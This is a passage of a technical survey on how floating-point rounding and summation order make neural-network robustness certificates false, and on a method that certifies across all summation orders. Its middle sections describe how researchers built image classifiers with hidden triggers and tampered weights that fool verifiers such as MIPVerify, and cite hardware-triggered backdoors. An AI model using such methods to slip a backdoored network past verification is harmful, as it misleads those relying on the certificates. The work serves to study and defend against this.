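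The remaining option is to ignore A and certify the executed network on B directly. This needs no comparison between platforms and can succeed when Δ is too large, but the verifier must model B's actual arithmetic. Manino and colleagues do this by translating the network into a C program and giving it to a general program verifier. Murray reports that their largest test network has 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solve few of the test problems. The new certificate also depends on the details of B's software. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd's method or to a bfloat16 accelerator would either invalidate such a guarantee or require a different analysis.

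## Certificates that rounding has refuted

Rounding can make a certificate false when a platform runs the network or when the certifier calculates a bound or a radius. Rounding in the certifier can make the certificate false even for a network computed in exact arithmetic. Murray argues that a sound method must account for both sources of error. Researchers have found false certificates from each source, some for ordinary trained networks and others for networks they altered to produce such failures.

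### Searching near the edge of the certified region

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier. It turns the question of whether any input in the ball gets a different class into an optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Because MIPVerify is complete, it should certify even inputs whose lowest margin in the ball is barely above zero. Such inputs nearly always exist, because moving gradually from a robust input to a misclassified one changes the lowest margin continuously from positive to negative, passing through arbitrarily small positive values.

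The search for a false certificate had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify still certifies it but no longer certifies a version darker by less than one ten-millionth of the original brightness.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the ball with almost the lowest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that image's pixel values, keeping those that lower the executed network's margin, and check after 1,000 rounds whether the class has changed.

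Jia and Rinard tested small networks trained to resist attacks. They took 32 certified images from each of two datasets and ran the search on each of their five PyTorch implementations of convolution. They found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
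| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, a variant of matrix multiplication from NVIDIA's library | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

MIPVerify issued one certificate per image and did not take the implementation into account. But on the same GPU, the search refuted four times as many CIFAR-10 certificates with Winograd's method as with either of the other two methods. Winograd's method also has the largest rounding errors of the five implementations.

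The total of 82 reflects the reach of the search more than the number of false certificates. Many searches failed because the verifier ran out of time before getting close enough to the edge. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 0.00000083, and in 18 of those the executed network already misclassified the starting image. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the two sources of error. Gurobi also rounds, since it works in float64, so some of the 82 certificates may have been false for the real-number network as well.

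Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection, because their loose bounds keep them from certifying borderline inputs. CROWN, the linear bound propagation method of Zhang and colleagues, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. That protection disappears if an attacker can choose the network. Jia and Rinard built one for which CROWN issued a certificate that was false under all five implementations. They exploited the way verifiers often merge several layers into one to save time. Merging gives the same result in real arithmetic but changes the rounding.

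### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

Lipschitz certifiers are also conservative, since they assume that the margin falls as steeply as the Lipschitz constant allows. Murray tested whether this slack is enough to absorb rounding in the network's execution, using the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, whose code comes with a machine-checked proof. That certifier calculates in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic could not cause a false certificate.

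Murray used the three float32 networks on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the certifier. The networks classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. One search started from a test image, found a nearby point in another class, and then narrowed in on the boundary between them. It stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network, each consisting of a certified input and a differently classified input inside its certified ball. Murray then rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic. The radii of the false certificates depended on the number format in which the network ran.

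| Number format | Approximate radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Changing one pixel by one brightness level moves an image by 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest float32 radius is about 2,000 times smaller, so no two distinct 8-bit images are within that radius of each other. The largest float16 radius corresponds to changing one pixel by more than two brightness levels.

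A user would care more about test images at the radii the networks were designed for: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Murray ran a standard attack with 200 steps and five restarts on every certified test image, allowing only images with valid 8-bit pixel values. It refuted no certificate on any of the three networks.

For rounding to refute a certificate, the combined rounding errors at the two images must exceed the amount by which the certified image passed the check plus the amount by which the check overstates the fall in the margin. Rounding errors in an ordinary float32 network are tiny, and most test images pass the check comfortably. The attack could have missed a counterexample, so this result is strong evidence but not proof.

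Murray then ran the same attack on the altered MNIST network described earlier and on similarly altered versions of the other two. The alteration made the output's rounding error about a million times larger. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same and the real-number margins hardly changed, so the certifier still approved most of the images. The attack now refuted hundreds of certificates at the standard radii.

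| Dataset | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower limits, because the attack does not find every counterexample. The Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, like the MNIST one, stayed close to their original accuracy, losing less than two percentage points.

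### Rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, studied certified radii that come out too large. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The distance from x to the boundary is exactly

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

For a linear classifier with w = (1, 1) and w·x + b = 1, the true radius is 1/√2, about 0.7071. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds √2 down to 1.41 and computes 1/1.41 as 0.709. An input 0.708 away from x can then lie across the boundary and still be inside the certified ball.

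An attacker's measurement of the distance can also be wrong, so Jin and colleagues used two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the distance computed with ordinary floating-point software is within the certified radius. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance must be within the radius. Only a success in the strong model proves that a misclassified input lies inside the certified ball.

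| Target of the attack | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Tiny neural network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Neural network with ordinary weights, Gurobi-based verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| Neural network trained to have only positive hidden weights, Gurobi-based verifier | 60.76% | not tested |

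The attack's success rate on random classifiers levels off near 50% in the weak model because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. For the digit classifiers, the attack had some success on 44 of the 45 pairs in the weak model but only 11 in the strong model.

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They found an adversarial image, measured its distance from the original, and then asked the verifier to certify that distance as a radius. On a network with a single hidden neuron, β-CROWN, a method behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images. Since they measured the distances only in the weak model, some of these apparent failures may come from rounding that made the distances too small, rather than from errors in the verifier.

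Much larger errors are possible in a network designed to cause them. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which rounding inside the solver hides part of the network's behaviour. They first tried many weight settings in a very small network, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every setting, with Gurobi and with two other solvers.

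They then added a hidden trigger to an MNIST classifier, so that a slight change to any image would switch its class. MIPVerify calculated that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images at a radius of 0.1, the same figure as for the original classifier, but the correct figure was 100%. The trigger works both in exact arithmetic and when the network runs normally, so these certificates were false in both cases.

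In preliminary tests, Zombori and colleagues ran four other verifiers with little adjustment. ReluVal, which propagates intervals, gave correct answers on the small network but could not process the MNIST classifier. The other three all certified some images on the classifier with the trigger:

- Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 images, although infinite and undefined values among its bounds suggest that a programming fault may have contributed.
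- nnenum wrongly certified 180 of 980 images and reached no verdict on the rest.
- RefinePoly wrongly certified 33 of 980 images.

RefinePoly combines an optimisation solver with DeepPoly, whose bounds are meant to allow for floating-point rounding. The 33 errors suggest that adding a solver that doesn't allow for rounding can undo DeepPoly's protection against rounding errors.

A Lipschitz certifier can fail more simply, when rounding makes its Lipschitz constant zero. Tobler and colleagues found that this could happen in the software of Leino and colleagues. Their toy network had two weights of size about 10⁻³⁸, near the bottom of float32's normal range. The squares of such numbers are too small for float32 and round to zero, so any norm computed from them is also zero. A constant of zero implies that the margin never changes, so the software certified every output at every radius, including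 the output for an input exactly on the decision boundary, where no positive radius is valid.

The same software contained two programming errors unrelated to number formats. One made the Lipschitz constants too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this error by rescaling an MNIST network's weights, and found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images that the software had certified at a radius of 1.58. More accurate arithmetic would not have prevented this, which is one reason they verified the program's code as well as its mathematics.

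### Outward rounding and exact fractions

Outward rounding rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so each number becomes an interval that is sure to contain the exact value. In the three-digit example, √2 becomes the interval from 1.41 to 1.42, and the radius becomes the interval from 0.704 to 0.710. The certifier reports the lower end, 0.704, which is safe because the true radius is larger, at 0.7071. When Jin and colleagues computed radii this way for the random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% in both threat models.

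Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius is easier but unsound, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In one constructed example, the radius was above 10¹⁶ and was wrong by about 1,000. The relative error was minute, but the absolute error exceeds any fixed allowance chosen for ordinary radii. Jin and colleagues report that they could attack a constructed classifier even after reducing its radius by 0.1.

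Exact fractions avoid rounding, but most square roots cannot be written as fractions, so Tobler and colleagues use a fraction that is provably no smaller than the root. Fractions also gain digits with every multiplication, so the program cuts intermediate values short and adds an upper limit on the resulting error. On a laptop, the one-off calculation of Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network.

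Murray cut the CIFAR-10 calculation to about 20 seconds, on a newer laptop, by running the slowest step in float64 and adding a proven bound on its rounding error. The resulting certified bounds barely changed. A certifier's arithmetic can therefore be sound without using fractions throughout. Verifiers that depend on optimisation solvers are harder to repair. Jia and Rinard note that exact solvers exist, but that nobody had shown them to be fast enough for neural networks. They add that every calculation used to set up the problem would also have to be exact.

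Correcting the arithmetic does not always invalidate certificates. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) trained small language classifiers that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. It computed certificates for film reviews in float64, then checked them again with outward rounding. None of the certificates in the main training study changed. The check relied on the measured, not proven, accuracy of the mathematical library, and it left out results from some other bounding methods. Still, the result suggests that float64 rounding in the certifier seldom matters for networks not designed to exploit it.

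Xie and Alanwar also state that their certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to a deployed float32 version. Using sound arithmetic in the certifier does not extend the certificates to the deployed version, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. Their certifier used exact fractions throughout and still issued the certificates that Murray refuted.

The guarantee from Jin and colleagues has the same limit. Outward rounding ensures that the reported radius is no larger than the exact value of R, but the formula for R assumes that the classifier itself computes w·x + b without error. The 0% success rate means that their attack found no remaining failures among random linear classifiers, but it doesn't rule out such failures.

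### How much the failures matter

It is fair to call most of these failures contrived. Jia and Rinard had to tune an image's brightness to one part in ten million. Murray's false certificates for unaltered float32 networks have radii too small to matter, and the attack on certified test images found no counterexamples. Jin and colleagues used unaltered test images, but their adversarial images lie at the edge of the certified ball. In one of their examples, the certified radius is 333.6087764918925 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, and the adversarial image is 333.6087764918924 away. Even an exact radius always has misclassified inputs just beyond it, so it hardly matters to the classifier's user if the true radius is 10⁻¹³ smaller.

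The failures with serious consequences all involve networks that someone altered or constructed. This threat is realistic when the person relying on the certificate did not train the network. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and Zombori and colleagues expect official bodies to certify networks that developers submit. In both cases, the supplier chooses the weights and may benefit from a false certificate.

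A certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot identify the dangerous networks, because it ignores rounding errors. Murray's original and altered networks differ in the size of those errors but have the same Lipschitz constants, nearly the same margins and similar accuracy. Murray's own check includes a limit on rounding errors, and it certifies nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

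When users train a network themselves in the usual way and run it in float32, the evidence suggests that rounding refutes certificates only at negligible radii. That evidence is narrow, because the search of test images covered three modest networks on one kind of CPU arithmetic. The finding does not extend to float16, where false certificates had radii thousands of times larger.

A real-number certificate offers little protection against deliberate tampering when a network comes from an untrusted source, and simple precautions only partly make up for this. Zombori and colleagues found that randomly changing each weight by up to one part in a billion left accuracy intact and disabled their trigger about half the time. When the trigger still worked, the change let MIPVerify detect the problem on 98.3% of test images. They offer this as a defence against their own attack and expect other attacks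 to get past it. Ordinary adversarial testing is no more dependable. One standard attack exposed the original trigger on more than 30% of images and another on more than 90%, but neither found it after a small change to the trigger.

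## Why bounds computed in one summation order can miss another

Outward rounding widens a verifier's intervals so that its own rounding errors can't produce a false certificate for the real-number network. Szász and colleagues prove that, even when the verifier computes in the executed network's number format, these intervals are guaranteed to cover that network's rounding errors only if the verifier also adds the terms of each sum in the network's order. With another order, the interval can contain the exact result and still exclude the number that the platform outputs.

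They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce when it is executed. They claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of is practically sound.

### A sum of three terms

One example is the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in float64. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring float64 numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists the three ways to group a three-term sum, which differ in which pair is added first. Two of the three are equivalent here because two of the terms are equal.

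A platform that starts with 2⁵³ + 1 rounds the result to 2⁵³ under the tie rule. Adding the second 1 gives 2⁵³ again, so the output is 2⁵³. A verifier that follows this order rounds its lower limit down to 2⁵³ at both steps. It rounds its upper limit up to 2⁵³ + 2 at the first step, and from 2⁵³ + 3 up to 2⁵³ + 4 at the second.

A platform that adds the two 1s first gets 2 and then 2⁵³ + 2, which float64 can represent. Nothing rounds, so a verifier that follows this order returns an interval of zero width. Szász tabulates the results:

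| Order | Float64 output | Interval from outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, so both are correct for the real-number calculation. But the second excludes 2⁵³, the output of a platform that uses the first order. The first interval contains both outputs, so a verifier that uses the first order avoids this error. Whether a verifier goes wrong therefore depends on its summation order, and an order that rounds less is riskier because it gives a narrower interval.

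The example also works with small numbers. Dividing every term by 2⁵³ gives 1 and two terms of about 10⁻¹⁶. The two outputs become 1 and 1 + 2⁻⁵², which differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

### Following the platform's order

By Proposition 6.1 in the paper by Szász and colleagues, a verifier's interval contains the platform's output if the verifier follows the platform's summation order step by step, in the same number format, and rounds outward.

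Suppose the platform has computed two partial sums, a and b, and the verifier has an interval containing each. The exact value of a + b lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. The verifier rounds the first sum down and the second up to get the endpoints of its new interval. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so this interval also contains the platform's rounded value of a + b. Repeating the argument for each operation extends it to the whole network.

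This guarantee still holds if the verifier uses a coarser format than the network, such as float32 for a float64 network. Every float32 number is also a float64 number, so rounding outward to float32 moves the limits at least as far as rounding outward to float64. If the verifier uses a finer format than the network, its bounds can miss the network's output. For example, summing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives exactly 1 with float64 intervals but 0 in a float32 network.

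Similarly, a verifier that rounds the product separately covers the results of fused multiply-add instructions, but one that assumes fused instructions can miss unfused results. In the earlier three-digit example, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, the first verifier gets the interval from 0 to 0.01, which contains both the fused result, 0.0001, and the unfused result, 0. The second gets exactly 0.0001, which excludes the unfused result.

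Verifiers seldom follow the network's summation order, even on the same machine. Gowal and colleagues, for example, multiply each layer's weights by the midpoints of the input intervals, and separately multiply the weights' absolute values by half the intervals' widths. The network performs neither of these sums when it classifies an image. To match the network's order, a developer would have to design the bound calculation to follow the deployed program's operations.

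### Arbitrary and sorted orders

The guarantee fails if the verifier adds in an arbitrary order (Proposition 6.2), as the three-term sum shows. Sorting the terms does not fix this in general (Proposition 6.3), although adding the largest term first does give the widest interval in the three-term example.

Small sums show how each obvious sorting rule can fail. In every row of this table, the sorted calculation involves no rounding, so the interval has zero width and excludes the result of summing in another order.

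| Sorting rule | Sorted sum | Interval | Another order | Its float64 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest magnitude first | (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 | (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ |
| Largest magnitude first | (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | exactly 1 | (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 |
| Lowest value first | (−2⁵³ + 1) + 2⁵³ | exactly 1 | (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 |
| Highest value first | (2⁵³ − 1) − 2⁵³ | exactly −1 | (−2⁵³ − 1) + 2⁵³ | 0 |

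Adding the term with the largest magnitude first fails when large terms of opposite sign cancel before a small term is added. Sums in neural networks nearly always mix positive and negative terms, so a verifier has to account for this cancellation.

### Linear relaxations and zonotopes

The methods that improve on plain intervals have the same weakness. Linear bound propagation obtains its linear limits on each score by substituting one layer's formula into the next and collecting the coefficients, which means multiplying weight matrices together. The network never multiplies these matrices together, because it computes and rounds the numbers in one layer before starting on the next.

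Substitution can also remove a rounding step. The expression (a + b) − b simplifies to a. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, with a = 0.001 and b = 1, the first addition gives 1.00 and the final result is 0. A linear bound derived from the simplified formula is exactly 0.001. Knowing the platform's fixed order doesn't help here, because the verifier's calculation has no step that corresponds to the platform's first addition.

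A zonotope describes each number in the network as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each ranging from −1 to 1. Because the numbers share unknowns, the verifier can cancel variations that offset each other, which it cannot do with plain intervals. But it still has to add up the central values and multiples in some order. If it rounds outward or adds an extra unknown to cover its own rounding, the result is guaranteed to contain the exact value, but not the rounded value the network gets by adding in a different order.

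Both methods rely on algebraic relationships that hold only approximately after rounding. Branch and bound doesn't remove the problem, since it applies the same kinds of bound to smaller cases. A sound method must explicitly allow for the network's own rounding in every summation order the platform might use.

### The search for the worst order

A verifier could in principle find the smallest and largest output that any order produces, but trying every order is feasible only for very short sums. Three terms can be grouped in 3 distinct ways, four in 15, ten in about 34 million, and twenty in about 8 × 10²¹. In a simple network for MNIST digits, each neuron in the first layer may add 784 products.

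Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. It is still a conjecture that finding the extreme outputs is intractable, but Kao and Wang prove a related result in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*. They consider a standard estimate of the worst-case rounding error for a given order, which is the unit roundoff multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the partial sums. They prove that finding the order with the smallest estimate is NP-hard when the terms have mixed signs.

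In the three-term example, adding the 1s first gives partial sums of 2 and 2⁵³ + 2, so the estimate is about 1, although the actual error is 0. Starting with 2⁵³ gives an estimate of about 2, and the actual error is 2. The estimate can therefore differ from the error. A verifier needs the lowest and highest values that the platform can output for every input in the ball. The hardness of minimising an estimate for one list of numbers doesn't establish how hard it is to find those values.

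Useful verifiers could still exist even if the conjecture were proved. Kao and Wang give a fast algorithm that, for 784 terms, finds an order whose estimate is at most 22 times the best possible. Similarly, a verifier doesn't have to find the worst order if it can prove a limit, even a loose one, that no order exceeds.

### Ten verifier configurations on an altered network

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on the platform. In one test it depended on the number format, and in others, of varying difficulty, it depended on the summation order. The altered network classified 98.11% of images correctly on some platforms and 0.11% on others, far below the 10% or so expected from random guessing among ten digits.

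They ran ten verifier configurations. None was sound on the precision test or on the hardest order test.

On the unfavourable platforms, the executed network already misclassifies almost every original image, so an attacker doesn't need to search the ball for a misclassified input. For those images, a certificate for the correct digit is false at any radius, including zero.

Passing one order test is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. In the three-term example, a verifier that starts with the large number computes an interval wide enough to contain both outputs, even though it doesn't analyze other orders. For a different sum, the same verifier's interval could miss an output computed in another order.

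Ordinary testing can miss the problem in a similar way. On a platform where the network behaves normally, accuracy tests find nothing wrong and an adversarial attack explores only that normal behaviour. Running the test images on the target machine would expose a network whose accuracy there is 0.11%, provided the test reproduces the conditions of actual use, including the batch size.

### Altered networks and ordinary ones

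One false certificate disproves a verifier's soundness, even if nobody would train such a network by accident. Szász and colleagues claim no more than this from the experiment, which doesn't show how often ordinary networks receive false certificates.

An attacker can exploit a mismatch between the platform a verifier assumes and the one used in production. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) show that someone who tampers with an image classifier can make different GPU models assign different classes to the same chosen image, with little effect on the classifier's overall accuracy.

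For networks that nobody has tampered with, the better objection is that margins are usually far larger than any change due to summation order. Murray's attack on the test images of ordinary float32 networks refuted no certificates, and Murray accepts that a real-arithmetic certifier is sound in practice for those networks, inputs and radii. But the attack used one standard form of execution, with each operation rounded separately, and did not search over GPU summation orders.

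Shanmugavelu and colleagues searched over summation orders in their tests of graph neural networks. With unmodified inputs from one dataset, the networks classified an average of 405 out of 500 nodes correctly. Under the most harmful orders the search found, the average fell to 402, a drop smaller than the usual variation between networks. When they instead disturbed the order by running matrix multiplications on the same GPU, the average was 403. At several strengths of adversarial attack, changing the order did not affect the average.

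This supports the objection for most inputs, but not for those very close to the boundary. Float32 summation order poses little risk to a developer who trained the network and uses certificates with comfortable margins, but the developer has to establish those margins first.

### Fixing the order

Proposition 6.1 suggests a remedy, which is to make the platform add in one known order and have the verifier use the same order. The idea predates work on neural network verification. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes fixing the grouping of a sum as a first approach to reproducible results.

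The same paper describes an alternative that makes the order irrelevant. The program lines the numbers up by place value and adds only a leading slice of their digits, narrow enough for the sum to be exact and therefore the same on every platform. To recover accuracy, it can add further slices in the same way and then combine the slice totals. Both remedies require changing the deployed program as well as the verifier.

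Szász and colleagues object to the fixed-order remedy because a network running across several complex GPUs may not have a single summation order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured how much the order varies by recording the sequence in which groups of threads added to a shared total on an NVIDIA GH200. They compared sequences using a correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.70, even with no other work on the GPU. Running other workloads or dividing the GPU into virtual partitions changed the order, but limiting its power had no notable effect. A customer who rents part of a shared GPU may not control the other workloads or the partitions.

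GPU matrix multiplication generally gives exactly the same result when repeated, so an operator who controls the software may be able to keep the summation order fixed. But the verifier's developer still needs to know what that order is.

Besides summation order, the verifier must account for how activation functions are implemented. Park and colleagues note that practical implementations of functions such as tanh and GELU can differ from the correctly rounded value by several units in the last digit, so the verifier must widen its intervals to cover those errors. ReLU doesn't have this problem because it involves no rounding.

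Computing the bounds in the platform's own summation order is sound for interval methods if that order is fixed and documented, but it ties each certificate to one platform. To cover three GPUs that use three different orders, the verifier has to compute the bounds three times, and an input is certified for all three only if every computation succeeds. This is manageable for a few machines, but not for a platform whose order can change in millions of ways between runs. The method also gives up the tighter bounds of linear relaxations and zonotopes, unless the developer extends those techniques to account for the network's rounding.

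## Certificates that hold for every summation order

A verifier can cover all summation orders at once if it allows for the largest rounding error that any of them can cause. A classical result in numerical analysis limits this error using only the number format, the number of terms and their sizes, so the verifier doesn't need the platform's summation order. Murray built a complete certification method on this result.

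### One limit for all orders

Most of a network's computation consists of dot products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ, in which weights multiply the numbers coming from the previous layer. Rounding each product multiplies that term by a factor 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. Park and colleagues define a summation order as a sequence of n − 1 steps, each of which replaces two of the remaining numbers with their rounded sum. A term goes through at most n − 1 of these steps, and each one multiplies it by another factor of this form, so rounding multiplies the term by at most n factors in total.

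The product of n factors lies between (1 − u)ⁿ and (1 + u)ⁿ, so it differs from 1 by at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

Adding up the errors of all the terms gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ × (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

The order determines how many factors each term collects, but the number never exceeds n. The limit therefore also holds on a platform that changes its order between runs. It also holds for fused multiply-add instructions, which skip some of the roundings. The formula needs an extra allowance of less than 10⁻⁴⁵ per product in float32 for products very close to zero, and it assumes that nothing overflows.

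Suppose a dot product has 1,000 terms and its absolute products sum to 100. In float32 the error is at most about 0.006, so two platforms can differ by at most about 0.012. In float16 the limit is about 63, which is useless because the exact result must lie between −100 and 100. Many analyses use a simpler but larger constant, nu/(1 − nu), which Higham and Mary (2019) call the traditional one in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*. In the float16 example it gives a limit of about 95, and it cannot be used from 2,048 terms onward, because nu reaches 1 there. Murray uses the exact form, which is valid for any number of terms.

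The limit also holds for the earlier example of adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in float64. These terms need no multiplication, so each collects at most two factors, and γ₂ times the sum of the terms is just over 2. The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both possible outputs, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, are within that distance of it. One of the orders produces an error of 2, so a limit that covers every order could not be much smaller.

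For most sums, the limit is far larger than necessary. If a platform adds 1,024 products in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only 10 additions. The error limit for this order is about 90 times smaller than the one that covers every order, but a developer who doesn't know the platform's order has to use the larger limit.

### How errors grow through the layers

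Murray applies this limit to networks of dense layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b called biases, and applies an activation function that involves no rounding, such as ReLU. The aim is to find a number D_ℓ for every layer ℓ such that the executed and real-number values after that layer differ by at most D_ℓ for any input in the ball.

The calculation needs to know how large the values can get, since larger numbers have larger rounding errors. Let r_ℓ be an upper limit on the Euclidean length of the list of values that the real-number network produces at layer ℓ. The input has length at most r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, and for a ReLU network each layer gives

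r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ r_(ℓ−1) + ‖b_ℓ‖

The spectral norm ‖W_ℓ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W_ℓ can stretch a vector. The vector the hardware computes can be slightly longer than the one exact arithmetic would give, but its length is at most r_ℓ + D_ℓ.

Before bounding a layer's rounding error, Murray's certifier checks that the layer cannot overflow. It computes the largest possible sum of absolute products for any neuron, enlarges it to allow for rounding, and adds the largest bias. This total and every individual product must be below the largest finite number in the format. The check uses the previous layer's error bound, and the current layer's error bound is valid only if the check passes, so the certifier completes both steps for each layer before moving to the next.

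The error starts at D₀ = 0, because the platform receives the input exactly. It then grows according to

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ

α_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ + γ ‖|W_ℓ|‖

β_ℓ = γ ‖|W_ℓ|‖ r_(ℓ−1) + u ‖b_ℓ‖ + an allowance for results near zero

In these formulas, γ stands for γₙ₊₁, where n is the number of inputs to the layer and the +1 accounts for adding the bias. The matrix |W_ℓ| contains the absolute values of the entries of W_ℓ. It appears because rounding errors depend on the sizes of the products, not on whether they cancel. The coefficient α_ℓ bounds how much the layer can magnify errors from earlier layers, and β_ℓ bounds the new error the layer adds.

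For example, suppose a float32 network has no biases, every ‖W_ℓ‖ is 1, every ‖|W_ℓ|‖ is 10 and r₀ is 10. If the first layer has 784 inputs, γ is about 0.000047 and D₁ is about 0.0047. If the second layer has 128 inputs, it adds about 0.0008, so D₂ is about 0.0055. If the spectral norms were larger than 1, the error from earlier layers would grow at every layer. The limits on the values would also grow, which would make the new errors larger.

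### The final check

At the last layer Murray bounds the error in each margin. The scores for two classes round separately, so their errors can add up even if the two classes have nearly the same weights. The calculation produces two limits for each competing class. E_centre applies at x itself, where the input has length ‖x‖, and E_ball applies throughout the ball, where the length can reach ‖x‖ + ε. The certifier issues a certificate if, for every competing class,

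observed margin at x − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

L is the Lipschitz constant of the real-number margin. The three subtractions match the steps described earlier, from the observed margin to the real-number margin at x, then across the ball, and then back to the executed margin. Murray proves that if this check and the overflow checks pass, the executed network assigns the certified class to every input in the ball that the format can represent. The certificate also holds for the real-number network.

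The worst-case limits can be much larger than the actual errors, so Murray tightens them by also running the network on x in float64. The certifier first tightens E_centre by measuring the distance between the float32 and float64 values at the last hidden layer and adding the float64 run's tiny worst-case error. The sum is a proved limit on the float32 error at x, usually far below the worst-case limit.

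E_ball must cover every input in the ball. The float64 run gives the size of each layer's values at x, and moving to another input in the ball changes them by at most ε times the product of the spectral norms of the layers up to that point. The sum of these two quantities and the float64 run's own error can replace r_ℓ. This sum is smaller than the worst-case r_ℓ, which assumes that every layer stretches the entire input as much as it can, so it gives a smaller bound on the rounding error.

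### Certifying one platform from a run on another

Murray's argument also works when one platform computes the scores for x and another classifies the other inputs in the ball. E_centre then applies to the first platform and E_ball to the second. This is an inference from the theorem. Murray states it for a single executed network and has not tested it on a second platform.

A margin observed on platform A therefore certifies any platform B that uses the same weights and obeys the same error model, even if B adds numbers in a different order or changes the order between runs. The developer doesn't need to run anything on B or know which machine it will be, and B may not exist yet. Proving that the certificate carries over takes no more work than the original certificate.

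A and B can use different number formats if each can represent the weights exactly. E_centre then uses A's unit roundoff and E_ball uses B's. Suppose the observed margin on a float64 server is 0.50, Lε is 0.40, and E_ball for float32 is 0.03. E_centre is negligible in float64, so 0.07 of the margin remains and the check certifies the float32 platforms. If the observed margin had come from a float32 run with an E_centre of 0.03, only 0.04 would remain.

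The tightened limits also transfer. The smaller r_ℓ describes the real-number network, so it applies to every platform. The measured error at x applies to the platform where the developer measured it, but the proof uses it only there. The developer must take the margin and the measurement from the same run, or from runs that give the same result.

Murray checked the proofs with Rocq, a program that verifies each logical step, but only for platforms that add the terms of each sum one after another. For platforms that use other orders, the guarantee relies on the classical limit derived above, which is proved in textbooks but not in Murray's Rocq development. The certifier is an unverified Python program, but Murray confirmed that its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the results of the verified certifier from Tobler and colleagues.

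### The cost in certified images

Murray tested the method on six networks, all trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. Three were the image classifiers from the earlier experiments, two classify handwritten characters (EMNIST), and one classifies particle-physics measurements (HIGGS). The table gives the verified robust accuracy for the real-number network and for float32 execution.

| Network | Radius | Real-number network | float32, worst-case limits | float32, tightened limits |
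|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
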